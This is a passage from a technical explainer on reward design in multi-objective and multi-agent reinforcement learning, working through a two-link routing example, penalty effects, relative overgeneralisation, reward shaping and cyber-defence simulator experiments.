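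Mixing also takes some care to carry out. The simplest method is to pick one policy for each day. A program that instead randomises each action cannot simply use the same percentages, because the two policies may lead the system into a given state at different rates. For neighbouring corners, which differ in one state, Luo and Pappas give the correct probability:

α = b × v1 / (b × v1 + (1 − b) × v2)

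Here b is the first policy's share of the desired mix of results, v1 and v2 are the fractions of time that the first and second policies spend in that state, and α is the probability of taking the first policy's action there. If v1 is 20% and v2 is 5%, α must be about 86% to produce a 60:40 mix of results.

Luo and Pappas assume a single decision-maker that sees the whole state. Routers that see only their local state also have to coordinate their random choices. If two routers independently choose the fast link 60% of the time, both use it 36% of the time, neither uses it 16% of the time, and only one uses it the remaining 48%. The average result depends on how the network performs when only one uses it, and may be worse than 76 Mbps with 6 incidents. A shared timetable avoids this problem.

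The team can also match the averages of the 60:40 mix without choosing at random, by scheduling three days of "always fast" and two days of "never fast" in every five. Roijers and colleagues give an example, adapted from work by White in 1982, with three actions that yield rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. If the discount factor is above 0.5, an agent that alternates between the first two actions does better on both objectives than one that always takes the third. The lowered "selective" therefore returns to the front only if the team is barred from randomising and also has to follow the same rule every day.

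Such requirements can have good reasons. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by tossing a coin may be inappropriate. A network operator might have promised customers a steady service, or might have too few staff to handle 10 incidents in one day.

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives a fuller example, an invented delivery task called Space Traders. A ship travels to another planet and back. On each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a shorter route with pirates, or a teleporter that is instantaneous but fails 15% of the time, so there are nine deterministic policies. The owner wants the quickest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. That policy takes the pirate route out and the safe route home, succeeds 90% of the time, and averages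 14.5 time units.

No weights select this policy, because it lies in a concave part of the Pareto front. But the owner could mix two other policies, teleporting out and returning by the safe route on 65% of trips and taking the safe route both ways on the rest. The mix succeeds 90.25% of the time and takes 13.225 units on average, so it is both more reliable and faster than this policy. Vamplew and colleagues nevertheless argue that many users would prefer the more consistent results of a deterministic policy.

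### Average results and single runs

An operator who objects to the 60:40 mix is judging each day separately. Researchers can score a policy that does different things on different days in two ways. The scalarised expected return is the score of the average result, and the expected scalarised return is the average of the daily scores.

Rădulescu and colleagues point out that the two methods always agree for a weighted sum, because a weighted sum depends only on averages. They can disagree for other scoring rules. Suppose the operator values a day with more than 6 incidents at nothing and any other day at its throughput, and the lowered "selective" has exactly 6 incidents every day.

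| Scoring rule | Method | Lowered selective | 60:40 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 5 | Score the average day | 40 | 46 |
| Weighted sum, w = 5 | Average the daily scores | 40 | 46 |
| Throughput, but 0 if incidents exceed 6 | Score the average day | 70 | 76 |
| Throughput, but 0 if incidents exceed 6 | Average the daily scores | 70 | 16 |

The mix just meets the limit on average, so it scores 76 if the score is calculated from the averages. But it breaks the limit on 60% of days and delivers 40 Mbps on the rest, so its average score is 16 if each day is scored separately. The operator has to decide which scoring method reflects the real need before anyone can judge whether the lowered "selective" is a good policy.

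Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate the choice with two commuters. One wants to keep travel costs within a monthly budget and arrive on time at least 75% of the time, so the average over the month matters. The other can't be late on any day, so each trip matters separately. In Space Traders, if the ship's owner needed every trip to meet the success requirement, the ship would have to take the safe route both ways, which takes 22 units of time instead of 14.5.

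### Is a single reward enough?

The limits of weighted sums are part of a wider dispute about whether one number can represent everything an agent should aim for. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a reward. The paper defines the reward as a scalar (a single number) and holds that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Its hypothesis is about the abilities an agent would develop, unlike the older reward hypothesis, which is about the goals that rewards can express.

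The best argument for scalar rewards is that a designer has great freedom in writing them and isn't limited to a weighted sum of throughput and incidents. Silver and colleagues note that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can produce any behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise scalar rewards in general in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, but they agree on this point for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. For example, a reward of 1 for every action that the lowered "selective" would take, and 0 for any other action, makes that policy optimal. But the designer must already know the policy to write such a reward, which leaves little for the agents to discover.

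A designer with several goals may still be able to use a scalar reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that a scalar reward can represent a set of preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms, and preferences with a fixed exchange rate between goals can satisfy all five. If the exchange rate depends on circumstances, such as the time of day, the designer can include those circumstances in the state. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that several leading algorithms for multiple objectives optimise weighted sums internally, including one that nominally works with limits.

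Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents should receive a separate reward for each objective. They accept that a scalar may be enough for some abilities, such as imitation and acquiring knowledge. Their main objections concern trade-offs:

- Linear weights miss policies that lie in dents in the Pareto front.
- No scalar can represent strict priorities. An operator who would not accept one extra incident for any amount of throughput, and who uses throughput only to break ties, has no finite exchange rate.
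- An agent trained on one fixed weighting has to learn again when priorities change. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car trained on a single reward needs retraining, while one that has learned about each objective separately can switch to a suitable policy at once.

The two groups also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case and expect solutions to special cases not to generalise. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists can also handle a scalar. Combining a list into a scalar, however, loses information.

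Much of the disagreement comes from what it means for a reward to express a goal. If it means making one desired policy optimal, scalar rewards do well. Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies in the order the user would. They prove that a scalar reward based on the current state and action can pass this test only if the user's ranking matches some fixed weighting of the objectives. Under this test, such a reward cannot express limits, strict priorities or the goal of making the worst objective as good as possible, except in trivial cases. The stricter test is more useful for network designers because learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

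A limit on average incidents shows how the failure happens. Suppose the operator wants as much throughput as possible with no more than 6 incidents a day on average. "Always fast" breaks the limit, so the operator prefers the lowered "selective". Now combine each of them with "never fast", in a 60:40 ratio:

| Policy | Throughput | Average incidents | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered selective | 70 Mbps | 6 | Yes |
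| Always fast | 100 Mbps | 10 | No |
| 60% lowered selective, 40% never fast | 58 Mbps | 3.6 | Yes |
| 60% always fast, 40% never fast | 76 Mbps | 6 | Yes |

The operator's preference has reversed, because the mix with "always fast" is now within the limit and delivers more. Independence, one of Bowling and colleagues' axioms, rules out this reversal. It requires that if you prefer A to B, you still prefer A after both are mixed with the same amount of C. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) makes the same argument about animals that gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Sometimes only a randomised policy is best under such a budget, whereas any scalar reward has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as every other policy.

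Another of the axioms, completeness, requires that for every pair of outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, drop this requirement and let human experts label two options as incomparable, as when one is faster and the other safer. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model of these labels that meets their basic requirements has a convex training loss, so training may settle on a fit that is not the best one.

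In the two-link network, the designer can build a daily limit on incidents into a scalar reward if the state includes the day's incidents so far. At the end of each day, the team's reward is that day's throughput if there were 6 incidents or fewer, and zero otherwise. This makes learning harder, because the state is larger and the reward comes only after millions of decisions. If the limit instead applies to the long-run average, the best policy with the lowered "selective" is the 60:40 mix, which no scalar reward can rank above both "always fast" and "never fast".

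## Why penalties can teach agents to avoid useful links

In the two-link example, "never fast" becomes the best policy once the charge per incident passes the switch point of 7.5 Mbps. If incidents are that harmful, the routers should stop using the risky link. But agents also abandon links that are worth the risk. Sometimes the reward penalizes a link more than its harm justifies or leaves out part of its benefit. In other cases the reward is accurate and the best policy uses the link, but the agents cannot carry out that policy or never learn it.

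### Charging more than the risk is worth

If each use of a link leads to an incident with probability q, and an incident costs c, then a fair charge equals the expected cost:

fair charge per use = q × c

In the two-link example, using the risky link instead of the protected one gains 60 Mbps for each hour of use. "Always fast" has 10 incidents a day, or 10/24 per hour. The operator would give up 5 Mbps for a whole day to avoid one incident, which is equivalent to 120 Mbps for one hour. The fair penalty is therefore 10/24 × 120 = 50 Mbps for each hour of use. This is less than the 60 Mbps gain, so using the risky link all day is better than never using it.

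A designer who subtracts a flat 70 per hour makes the link look worse than the protected one. Designers can easily make this mistake by subtracting c for every use, as though every use led to an incident. The penalty is then 1/q times the fair one. That factor is only 2.4 here, but it would be 10,000 if one use in 10,000 led to an incident.

A flat charge can also be right on average and still produce the wrong policy. Suppose that attackers are more active for six hours of the day:

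| Part of the day | Incidents | Fair charge per hour | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six dangerous hours | 4 | 80 | 60 |
| Other 18 hours | 6 | 40 | 60 |

The routers should use the risky link only in the 18 safer hours. They would then average 85 Mbps and 6 incidents a day, the same as "selective". But a flat penalty makes the link worth using in every hour if it is below 60, and in no hour if it is above 60. A penalty of between 3.75 and 7.5 Mbps per incident makes the link worth using only in the safer hours, because the total penalty is larger in the dangerous ones.

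Penalizing only actual incidents has a drawback when they are rare, because the agent has to learn q from experience. Suppose a breach occurs in one hour out of 1,000 on average and carries a penalty of 30,000 points, so the expected penalty is 30 points an hour, while using the link gains 60 points an hour over the alternative. In its first 1,000 hours on the link, an agent has a 26% chance of suffering two or more breaches. Its average penalty is then at least 60 points an hour, so the link looks no better than the alternative. If the agent stops using the link, it collects no more data and can't correct its estimate. An agent that has no breaches in the first 1,000 hours, which happens 37% of the time, underestimates the risk, but it keeps using the link and so eventually corrects its estimate.

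### Benefits the reward leaves out

A link that carries little traffic can still be valuable as a backup if another link fails. Suppose attacks become more frequent and the fair penalty for using the risky link rises to 75 per hour. Full use of the link now yields a net reward of −15 per hour, so a reward that counts only throughput and incidents favours dropping it completely.

But suppose also that the protected link fails for one hour in every 200, and that an hour with no working connection costs the operator 4,000 points in compensation to customers. A ready backup is then worth 4,000/200 = 20 points an hour. Sending 1% of the traffic over the risky link might be enough to keep it ready, because the routers would then have recent measurements of its delay. This would lower the reward by only 0.15 points an hour. The best policy is therefore to send a little traffic over the risky link,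 but the reward doesn't encourage this unless it includes the cost of an outage. Even with that term, the agents won't learn to keep the backup ready if the protected link never fails in training, because they will never receive the outage penalty.

Some learning methods make this worse by using only the link they currently rate best. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* criticises Q-routing, which Boyan and Littman introduced in 1993, for this. Q-routing sends all of a router's traffic for a given destination over the link with the best estimate. It does not try the other links while that estimate stays best, so it can miss an improvement elsewhere in the network.

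### Two packets and one fast link

A penalty can also teach agents to avoid a useful link because they have no way of sharing it. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* includes a simple experiment in which two links connect router A to router B. The fast link takes 1 time step but has room for only one packet, while the slow link takes 6 steps and has room for two. At every step, A has two packets to send and independently chooses the fast link for each with probability p. If both packets go to the fast link, the network drops one and the reward falls by a penalty d.

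| Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both packets on the fast link | p² | −1 − d |
| One packet on each link | 2p(1 − p) | −7 |
| Both packets on the slow link | (1 − p)² | −12 |

Multiplying each reward by its probability and adding the results gives:

expected reward = (1 − d)p² + 10p − 12

When d is above 6, this is highest at p = 5/(d − 1). A larger penalty therefore leads to less use of the fast link:

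| Drop penalty d | Best p | Steps with a dropped packet | Steps with the fast link empty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50% | 25% | 25% | −9.5 |
| 21 | 25% | 6.25% | 56.25% | −10.75 |
| 101 | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | −11.75 |
| Any value, with one packet on each link at every step | – | 0% | 0% | −7 |

The experiment used d = 21, and the router learned to choose the fast link about 25% of the time. This was better than always using the fast link, which scores −22, or always using the slow link, which scores −12. But the coordinated split in the last row scores −7 and drops nothing, whatever the value of d.

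The problem here arises within a single router, whose policy cannot make one packet's link depend on the other's. Given that restriction, 25% is the right answer for d = 21, and changing the penalty only trades dropped packets against an idle link. If d is below 6, dropping a packet lowers the reward less than delivering it slowly, so sending both packets to the fast link scores higher than the coordinated split. Letting the router alternate between the links solves the problem. Separate routers would need a timetable or a signal to do the same. Without one, they can both detect that a link is free, move to it, and leave when it becomes congested, a pattern network engineers call flapping.

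Penalising conflicts does less harm when agents have good alternatives. *Coordination Matters* (2026) trained five agents to divide 12 tasks between them on a small grid, with and without a penalty of 1 for each agent that lost a conflict over a task. The penalty reduced conflicts by 22.4%, 11.7% or 3.8%, depending on the learning method, and the team's score on the tasks changed by less than 0.4%. The score may have changed so little because there were more tasks than agents, so an agent that avoided a contested task could often take another. In the two-link experiment, the only alternative is a link that takes six times as long.

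### When one router learns before another

An agent can also avoid a good route because other agents have not yet learned to do their part. The same routing study shows this in a triangle of three routers, A, B and C, where the only penalty is the packets' trip times. The direct link from A to C takes 3 steps, and the route through B is shorter. Early in training, though, B sends packets for C over the wrong link half the time, so A learns to avoid B. Once B has learned to forward packets correctly, A switches to the shorter route.

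Suppose the links from A to B and from B to C each take 1 step, and B forwards a packet correctly with probability r. If a mistake returns the packet to A, which tries B again, the average trip takes 2/r steps. That is 4 steps when r is 50% and 2 steps when r is 100%, so the route through B is faster on average than the 3-step direct link once r exceeds two thirds.

Avoiding B was the correct choice for A at the start, and it did no lasting damage for two reasons. The policies in this study never reduce the probability of any link to zero, so A still tried the route occasionally. B also had its own packets to send to C, so it could learn without any traffic from A. If B had handled only A's packets, A's avoidance would have deprived B of most of the experience it needed to improve.

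A penalty for using B's link would make A avoid it for longer. If the penalty is 0.5 each time a packet goes from A to B, the route becomes worthwhile only when B is right 83% of the time. If the penalty is 1 or more, the route is never better than the direct link.

### Risks that agents have to take together

Some links are useful only if several agents use them at once. Suppose two routers can each choose between a relay and a safe route. If both choose the relay, each earns 10. A router that chooses the relay alone earns −k, and the safe route earns 5 whatever the other router does. If x is the probability that the partner chooses the relay, then the relay is the better choice when:

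10x − k(1 − x) > 5, so x > (5 + k)/(10 + k)

The best joint outcome is always for both routers to use the relay, and neither receives the penalty when they do. Even so, k determines how likely a router's partner must be to use the relay before the router benefits from trying it. This threshold falls to (5 + k)/(15 + 2k) if the reward is shared, because a router on the safe route then also receives −k when its partner uses the relay alone.

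| Penalty k | Threshold if only the lone user pays | Threshold if both pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 75% | 43% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 47% |
| 90 | 95% | 49% |

Below the threshold, each router learns to use the relay less, which gives the other even less reason to use it. Both end up on the safe route, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither router can do better by changing its own action alone. Using the relay together is also a Nash equilibrium, and a better one, but to reach it both routers must switch at the same time.

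The relay is harder to learn when it needs more partners. If k is 30 and the relay needs three other agents, all three must join at least 87.5% of the time. If they decide independently, each must join with a probability of at least 95.6%. Exploration, or deliberate experimentation, adds to the difficulty. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives the probability that at least one of n agents is exploring as 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is each agent's exploration rate. With ten agents and a rate of 5%, at least one is exploring on 40% of steps. If any exploratory move breaks the relay, agents that have learned to use it together may learn to avoid it again.

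### From the penalty game to relative overgeneralisation

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied this effect in small games with a shared reward. In the paper's penalty game, two agents each choose action a, b or c. They earn 10 if both choose a or both choose c, and 2 if both choose b. If one chooses a and the other c, they receive a penalty k, which is zero or negative. Every other combination earns 0.

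Against a partner that chooses at random, action a earns (10 + k)/3 on average and action b earns 2/3, so b looks better when the penalty exceeds 8. At k = −100, a averages −30. Claus and Boutilier found that agents facing this penalty were almost certain to settle on b and earn 2 instead of 10. The smaller the penalty, the more often they reached one of the best outcomes.

Their climbing game shows how agents can improve step by step and still miss the best outcome:

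| | Second agent: a | Second agent: b | Second agent: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First agent: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the second agent chooses at random, the first agent's average reward is −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Both agents therefore start with c and earn 5. One of them then discovers that switching to b raises the reward to 6, and the other follows, which raises it to 7. They stop there because reaching 11 would require both to switch to a at the same time, and if only one switches, the team's reward falls by 37 points.

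In Claus and Boutilier's simpler coordination test, agents that could see each other's actions did only slightly better than agents that could not. Agents that see each other's actions learn that the joint action (a, a) is worth 11, but this helps little because they still choose actions according to what they expect their partner to do.

Researchers now call this problem relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges each action by its average result over everything its partners might do, so it prefers an action that is tolerable whatever they do to one that is excellent only when they choose the right action. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, trace the term to work by Wiegand in 2004. Penalties widen the gap between the actions' averages, but Wei and Luke give an example in which the gap exists without penalties. Two agents earn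 10 if both choose a and nothing if only one does, while the combinations of b and c earn between 5 and 7. Action a averages 3.3 with a partner who chooses at random and c averages 4.3, so the agents tend to settle on c, which earns them 7.

Wei and Luke state that relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per agent. This is because a partner choosing at random between two actions joins half the time, and the threshold for a shared reward in the relay game is always below half. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an example with three actions, in which a team earns 3 if both agents take the risky action, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The risky action is the better choice when the partner joins with a probability above 2/5. A random partner joins only a third of the time, so both agents learn to avoid it.

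Agents can learn to avoid the better action even when there are only two actions, if they do not start at random. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a shared reward of 2 if both agents choose the better action, 1 if both choose the worse one, and 0 otherwise. This is the relay game at k = 0 with every reward divided by 5. If both agents start with a probability below 1/3 of choosing the better action, gradient-based learning pushes both probabilities to zero. Earlier training under a harsher penalty could leave agents in this position, and removing the penalty would not bring them back to the better action.

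Two actions are also enough if the penalty applies only to an agent that uses the link alone, because the threshold can then be above half. Game theorists call such a game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) tested a stag hunt from a grid of 441 pairs of starting probabilities. Ordinary gradient-based learning reached the cooperative outcome from 27% of them. A method that accounts for the partner's learning raised this to 42.6%, so most starting points still led to the worse outcome.

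The problem also occurs in larger tasks. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) introduced a test in which eight agents hunt prey on a grid. Two adjacent agents that try to catch the same prey together earn 10, and an agent that tries alone incurs a penalty. Several standard methods scored zero because the agents stopped trying to catch anything and so never experienced the reward for a joint catch. Tao, Wang and colleagues varied the penalty in the same kind of task in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Every method they tested did well with no penalty. As the penalty rose to 2 and then 5, agents trained with existing methods increasingly avoided the catch action, and their scores fell to about zero. The penalty doesn't change the value of a successful joint catch, so the drop came from the learning process.

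### Learning methods that discount penalties

If penalties mostly reflect partners' early mistakes, an agent can learn better by giving those penalties less weight. The simplest method is to remember only the best reward each action has produced. Matignon and colleagues describe such a method, published by Lauer and Riedmiller in 2000, which is certain to find the best joint policy if the environment contains no randomness.

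Remembering only the best result is dangerous with risky links because their outcomes are random. Suppose a link gives a reward of 10 on 90% of uses and −50 on the other 10%, when an attack succeeds. Its average reward is 4, so a safe route that always gives 5 is better. An agent that remembers only the best result records 10 for the risky link and keeps using it, because it treats real attacks as though they were its partners' mistakes.

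Two compromises reduce this error. Hysteretic learning, which Matignon and colleagues developed, raises an estimate quickly after a good result and lowers it slowly after a bad one. Lenient learning, which Wei and Luke use, ignores most bad results at first, while the agent's partners are still behaving erratically. It gradually counts more of them, moving the estimate towards the true average, as penalties become more likely to come from the environment.

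Tao and colleagues search for the best joint action in rounds. In one of their examples, two agents can earn 8, 5 or 3 by matching their actions, but a failed attempt at the 8 earns −12. The first round finds the 5. The second round scores each joint action by how much it improves on 5, counting anything worse as 0. The 8 becomes a 3 and every other reward, including the −12s, becomes 0, so the best joint action is now easy to find. This method did best in their hunting task, even with the largest penalty.

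Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a strong enough bonus for random behaviour also prevents agents from getting stuck. The agents then approach the best policy for the reward plus the bonus, which may differ from the best policy for the reward alone.

### When avoidance is correct

Avoiding a link is right if its fair charge exceeds everything it contributes, including its value as a backup. It can also be right to avoid a link that would be worth using with better partners. At k = 30, a router whose partner joins the relay 80% of the time averages 10 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.2 = 2 by using the relay, compared with 5 on the safe route, so the safe route is better unless the partner can be made more reliable.

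*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) measured this trade-off in a repeated stag hunt. Two agents earn 4 each for cooperating and 2 each for playing safe, and an agent that cooperates alone earns nothing. Agents with little aversion to risk learned to cooperate and earned a team return of about 60, while strongly risk-averse agents played safe and earned about 20. When the partner's behaviour was made noisy, the cooperative agents lost much of their return and the risk-averse agents kept most of theirs. Which agents are better depends on how often partners will fail in practice, and training with reliable partners doesn't show that.

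Some penalties improve teamwork with unfamiliar partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and penalised them for entering certain situations. On three additional kitchen layouts, agents trained without the penalty performed worst with partners from other training runs. Performance improved as the penalty rose from zero, then declined when it became too large.

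A link can also be harmful even when every user finds it attractive. The early routing study tested a case of Braess's paradox, in which adding a path to a network makes everyone slower. Six packets travel from A to B, and the cost of each node rises with its traffic. Without the extra path, the best split costs each packet 83. With it, the average rises to 92 if each packet takes its own lowest-cost route. The learning routers all received the same reward, and they kept the cost at 83 by sending nothing over the extra path.

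To test whether avoiding the link is a mistake, a designer can make all the agents use it together for a trial period, with the best coordination available, and compare the results with those of avoidance using the operator's real costs. Testing agents one at a time is not enough, because an agent using the link alone always does badly.

### Penalties that leave the best policy unchanged

A penalty can speed up learning without making any useful link less attractive in the end, as long as the best policy never incurs it. The early routing study used such a penalty with six routers, each connected to all the others by links with a delay of 1 step and unlimited capacity. It subtracted 100 points whenever a packet returned to a node it had recently visited. Learning became much faster, even though every router was penalized for any one router's mistake. Going round a cycle takes time and brings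 a packet no closer to its destination, so the best policy contains no cycles and remains the best however large the penalty is.

According to the study, this guarantee fails when links have limited capacity, because one packet's route can then affect another packet. Suppose a router has a full queue and its outgoing link to the destination is busy. Sending a packet to a neighbour and back might take 2 steps and give the link time to clear, while dropping the packet incurs a 21-point penalty. The detour is better, but with a cycle penalty of 100 the router will drop the packet.

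Even where the guarantee holds, the penalty can delay learning. In the triangle network, a packet that B wrongly returns to A has completed a cycle. If the 100-point penalty applied to that cycle, A would prefer the direct link until B forwarded more than 99% of packets correctly, up from 67% without the penalty. The best policy would still send packets through B, but A would take longer to learn it.

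Potential-based shaping is a more general method. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

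Here γ is the discount factor. For a packet, the potential could be minus the estimated number of hops to its destination, so that each hop in the right direction earns a reward immediately. Over a whole run, the extra rewards cancel:

(γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)) + γ(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + … = −Φ(s0)

Every term except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total depends only on the starting state. The agent's policy can't change that state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A bonus for progress without a matching deduction for moving away can change the ranking, because an agent can collect it repeatedly by going round in circles.

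The shaping formula and the learning algorithm must use the same γ. Suppose an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10, and then back. If the shaping formula uses γ = 1 while the agent discounts at 0.95, the agent gains 10 and then loses 9.5 after discounting, so it earns a net reward of 0.5 for returning to where it started. If both use 0.95, the gain and the loss are each 9.5 and cancel out. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used mismatched values in most of its experiments and reported that the practical effect was negligible in its case.

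The cancellation also means potential-based shaping cannot represent a real loss. If the potential is −20 while a packet is on the risky link and 0 elsewhere, the agent is penalized when the packet enters the link and gets the same discounted amount back when it leaves. An operator who wants fewer incidents needs a penalty that reflects q × c and that the agents don't get back.

The guarantee is weaker with several agents. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the earlier proofs to teams. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves every Nash equilibrium and creates no new ones, and that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this in every game. But a game may have several equilibria, and shaping can change which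 one the agents reach. In the relay game, using the relay together and playing safe together both remain equilibria, so the choice of potential may lead the routers to the relay or away from it.

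## What happened when the weights were changed in experiments

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute, compared five reward formulas for programs that defend a computer network. Most of the tests used Yawning Titan, a simple simulator in which an attacker spreads along a chain of 2 to 50 computers. The attacker strikes on 90% of steps and always succeeds. The defender can scan the network, restore one computer to a clean state or place a decoy.

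For each combination of reward, network size and order of play, the researchers trained 25 agents and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Returns from different reward formulas are in different units, so the researchers compared the agents by the number of compromised nodes. They counted these nodes both during each step and at its end, and used the larger count so that an attack still counted if the defender immediately reversed it.

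| Reward at each step | Average number of compromised nodes |
|---|---|
| +1 if no node is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if no node is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised node, minus a penalty for each action | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised node | 6.29 |
| −1 if all nodes are compromised | 10.29 |

The formula with action penalties is closest to the weighted sums that such simulators normally use. It deducts 0.5 points for restoring a node and 0.25 for placing a decoy. Researchers call the two formulas that count compromised nodes dense, because they give a graded signal at almost every step. The other three are sparse, because they respond only to extreme outcomes.

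The choice of reward formula mattered more on large networks. With two nodes, the average number of compromised nodes was between 0.60 and 1.19 for all five formulas. With 50 nodes, it was 6.58 for the best sparse reward and 16.06 for the dense reward with action penalties.

Removing the action penalties hardly changed the overall average. The published breakdown by network size contains an error. It lists 8.73 compromised nodes for the action-penalty formula on five-node networks, but the figure should be about 1.65 to match the overall average of 6.21. When the researchers repeated the tests with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, the penalties did more harm, with an average of 5.44 compromised nodes with them and 3.80 without. The difference came entirely from the 50-node networks.

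### A wrong reward and a hard one

The worst sparse reward and the dense rewards failed for different reasons. An agent that loses a point only when all nodes are compromised has no reason to protect more than one of them. In the tests where the attacker moved first and decoys were available, agents trained this way earned an average return of 0.0, the highest possible, with 9.3 nodes compromised. They had learned to maximise a reward that did not match the goal. Bates and colleagues add that this penalty becomes rarer as the agent improves, leaving it less and less to learn from.

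Agents trained on the dense rewards missed a policy that would have earned them far more. In the same tests, agents trained on +1 for a clean network restored a node on every step, and no node was still compromised at the end of any step. That policy would earn 0 under the formula that only counts compromised nodes, and −50 under the one with action penalties, for 100 restorations at 0.5 points each. The agents trained on those two formulas averaged −493 and −658, respectively. Changing the relative weights of restorations and compromised nodes would therefore not have addressed the main problem.

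Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards push agents towards worse solutions. They ruled out negative rewards as an alternative explanation, because on ten-node networks agents did about as badly with a reward of +1 per clean node as with −1 per compromised node.

Part of the gap may also come from the size of the rewards. On a 50-node network, the dense penalty can reach 50 points a step. When the researchers added constants to the sparse reward, they found that in their standard software, large predicted returns could crowd out policy updates. After they separated policy updates from updates to the return predictions and adjusted the training settings, the constants made little difference in most tests. They report no such correction for the dense rewards.

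### A smaller gap and a different kind of damage

The same researchers also used MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with 13 computers in three zones and 145 possible defensive actions. The attacker tries to reach and disrupt an operational server. The standard reward is a dense weighted sum that subtracts 10 points when the attacker disrupts the server, 1 for each restoration, 1 for each step an office ("enterprise") computer is compromised, and 0.1 for each step an ordinary user's computer is compromised.

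The best sparse reward here gave +1 when no computer was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the user zone. Its advantage was small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two averages overlapped slightly.

| Result | Standard dense reward | Best sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised computers, average | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Compromised computers, worst 5% of tests | 2.02 | 3.11 |
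| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Privileged access to office computers per episode | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Privileged access to user computers per episode | 4.20 | 20.64 |
| Restorations per episode | 85.6 | 66.3 |

Agents with the sparse reward kept the attacker mostly on user computers, but the attacker disrupted the server about nine times as often as it did against agents with the standard reward. An operator who depends on that server might prefer the standard reward. The researchers' score doesn't account for the server's importance to that operator, because it gives every computer a weight of 1. Agents with the standard reward averaged −0.99 a step on MiniCAGE's own scoring and those with the sparse reward averaged −1.37, although the sparse-reward agents had the better median.

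Surprisingly, agents that lost a point for each computer they restored made more restorations (86) than agents with the sparse reward (66), which lost nothing for restoring. They also made 57 of those restorations on office computers, while the sparse-reward agents made 63 of theirs on user computers. The relative sizes of the penalties may explain this. The penalty for restoring a computer equals the penalty for leaving a user computer compromised for ten steps, or an office computer for one. The immediate penalties therefore discourage restoring user computers, even though the attacker has to pass through them to reach the rest of the network.

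When the researchers combined the sparse reward with a penalty of 1 for disrupting the server, the worst event, disruptions rose from 0.28 to 2.56 per episode. Agents trained on that penalty alone had 4.93 disruptions per episode.

Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are better everywhere. Their episodes begin with a clean or nearly clean network, so an agent can earn the +1 almost immediately, which would not be true in many other tasks. Real attackers don't take turns and may adapt, and the score relies on information available only in a simulator. Each defender also worked alone. According to the paper, earlier work on CAGE 4, a version with several defenders, had not examined how reward structure affects performance or risk.

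### A fairness penalty that backfired

In their May 2026 course report, *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu added a fairness penalty to Aurora's original formula. The penalty is a weight times the amount by which a program's throughput exceeds its estimated fair share. They trained one program for each weight. Each program then ran alone on a link for 50 steps before an unmodified Aurora joined it.

They measured fairness with Jain's index, which for two programs with throughputs x1 and x2 is:

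J = (x1 + x2)² / (2 × (x1² + x2²))

The index is 1 when both have the same throughput and 0.5 when one takes everything.

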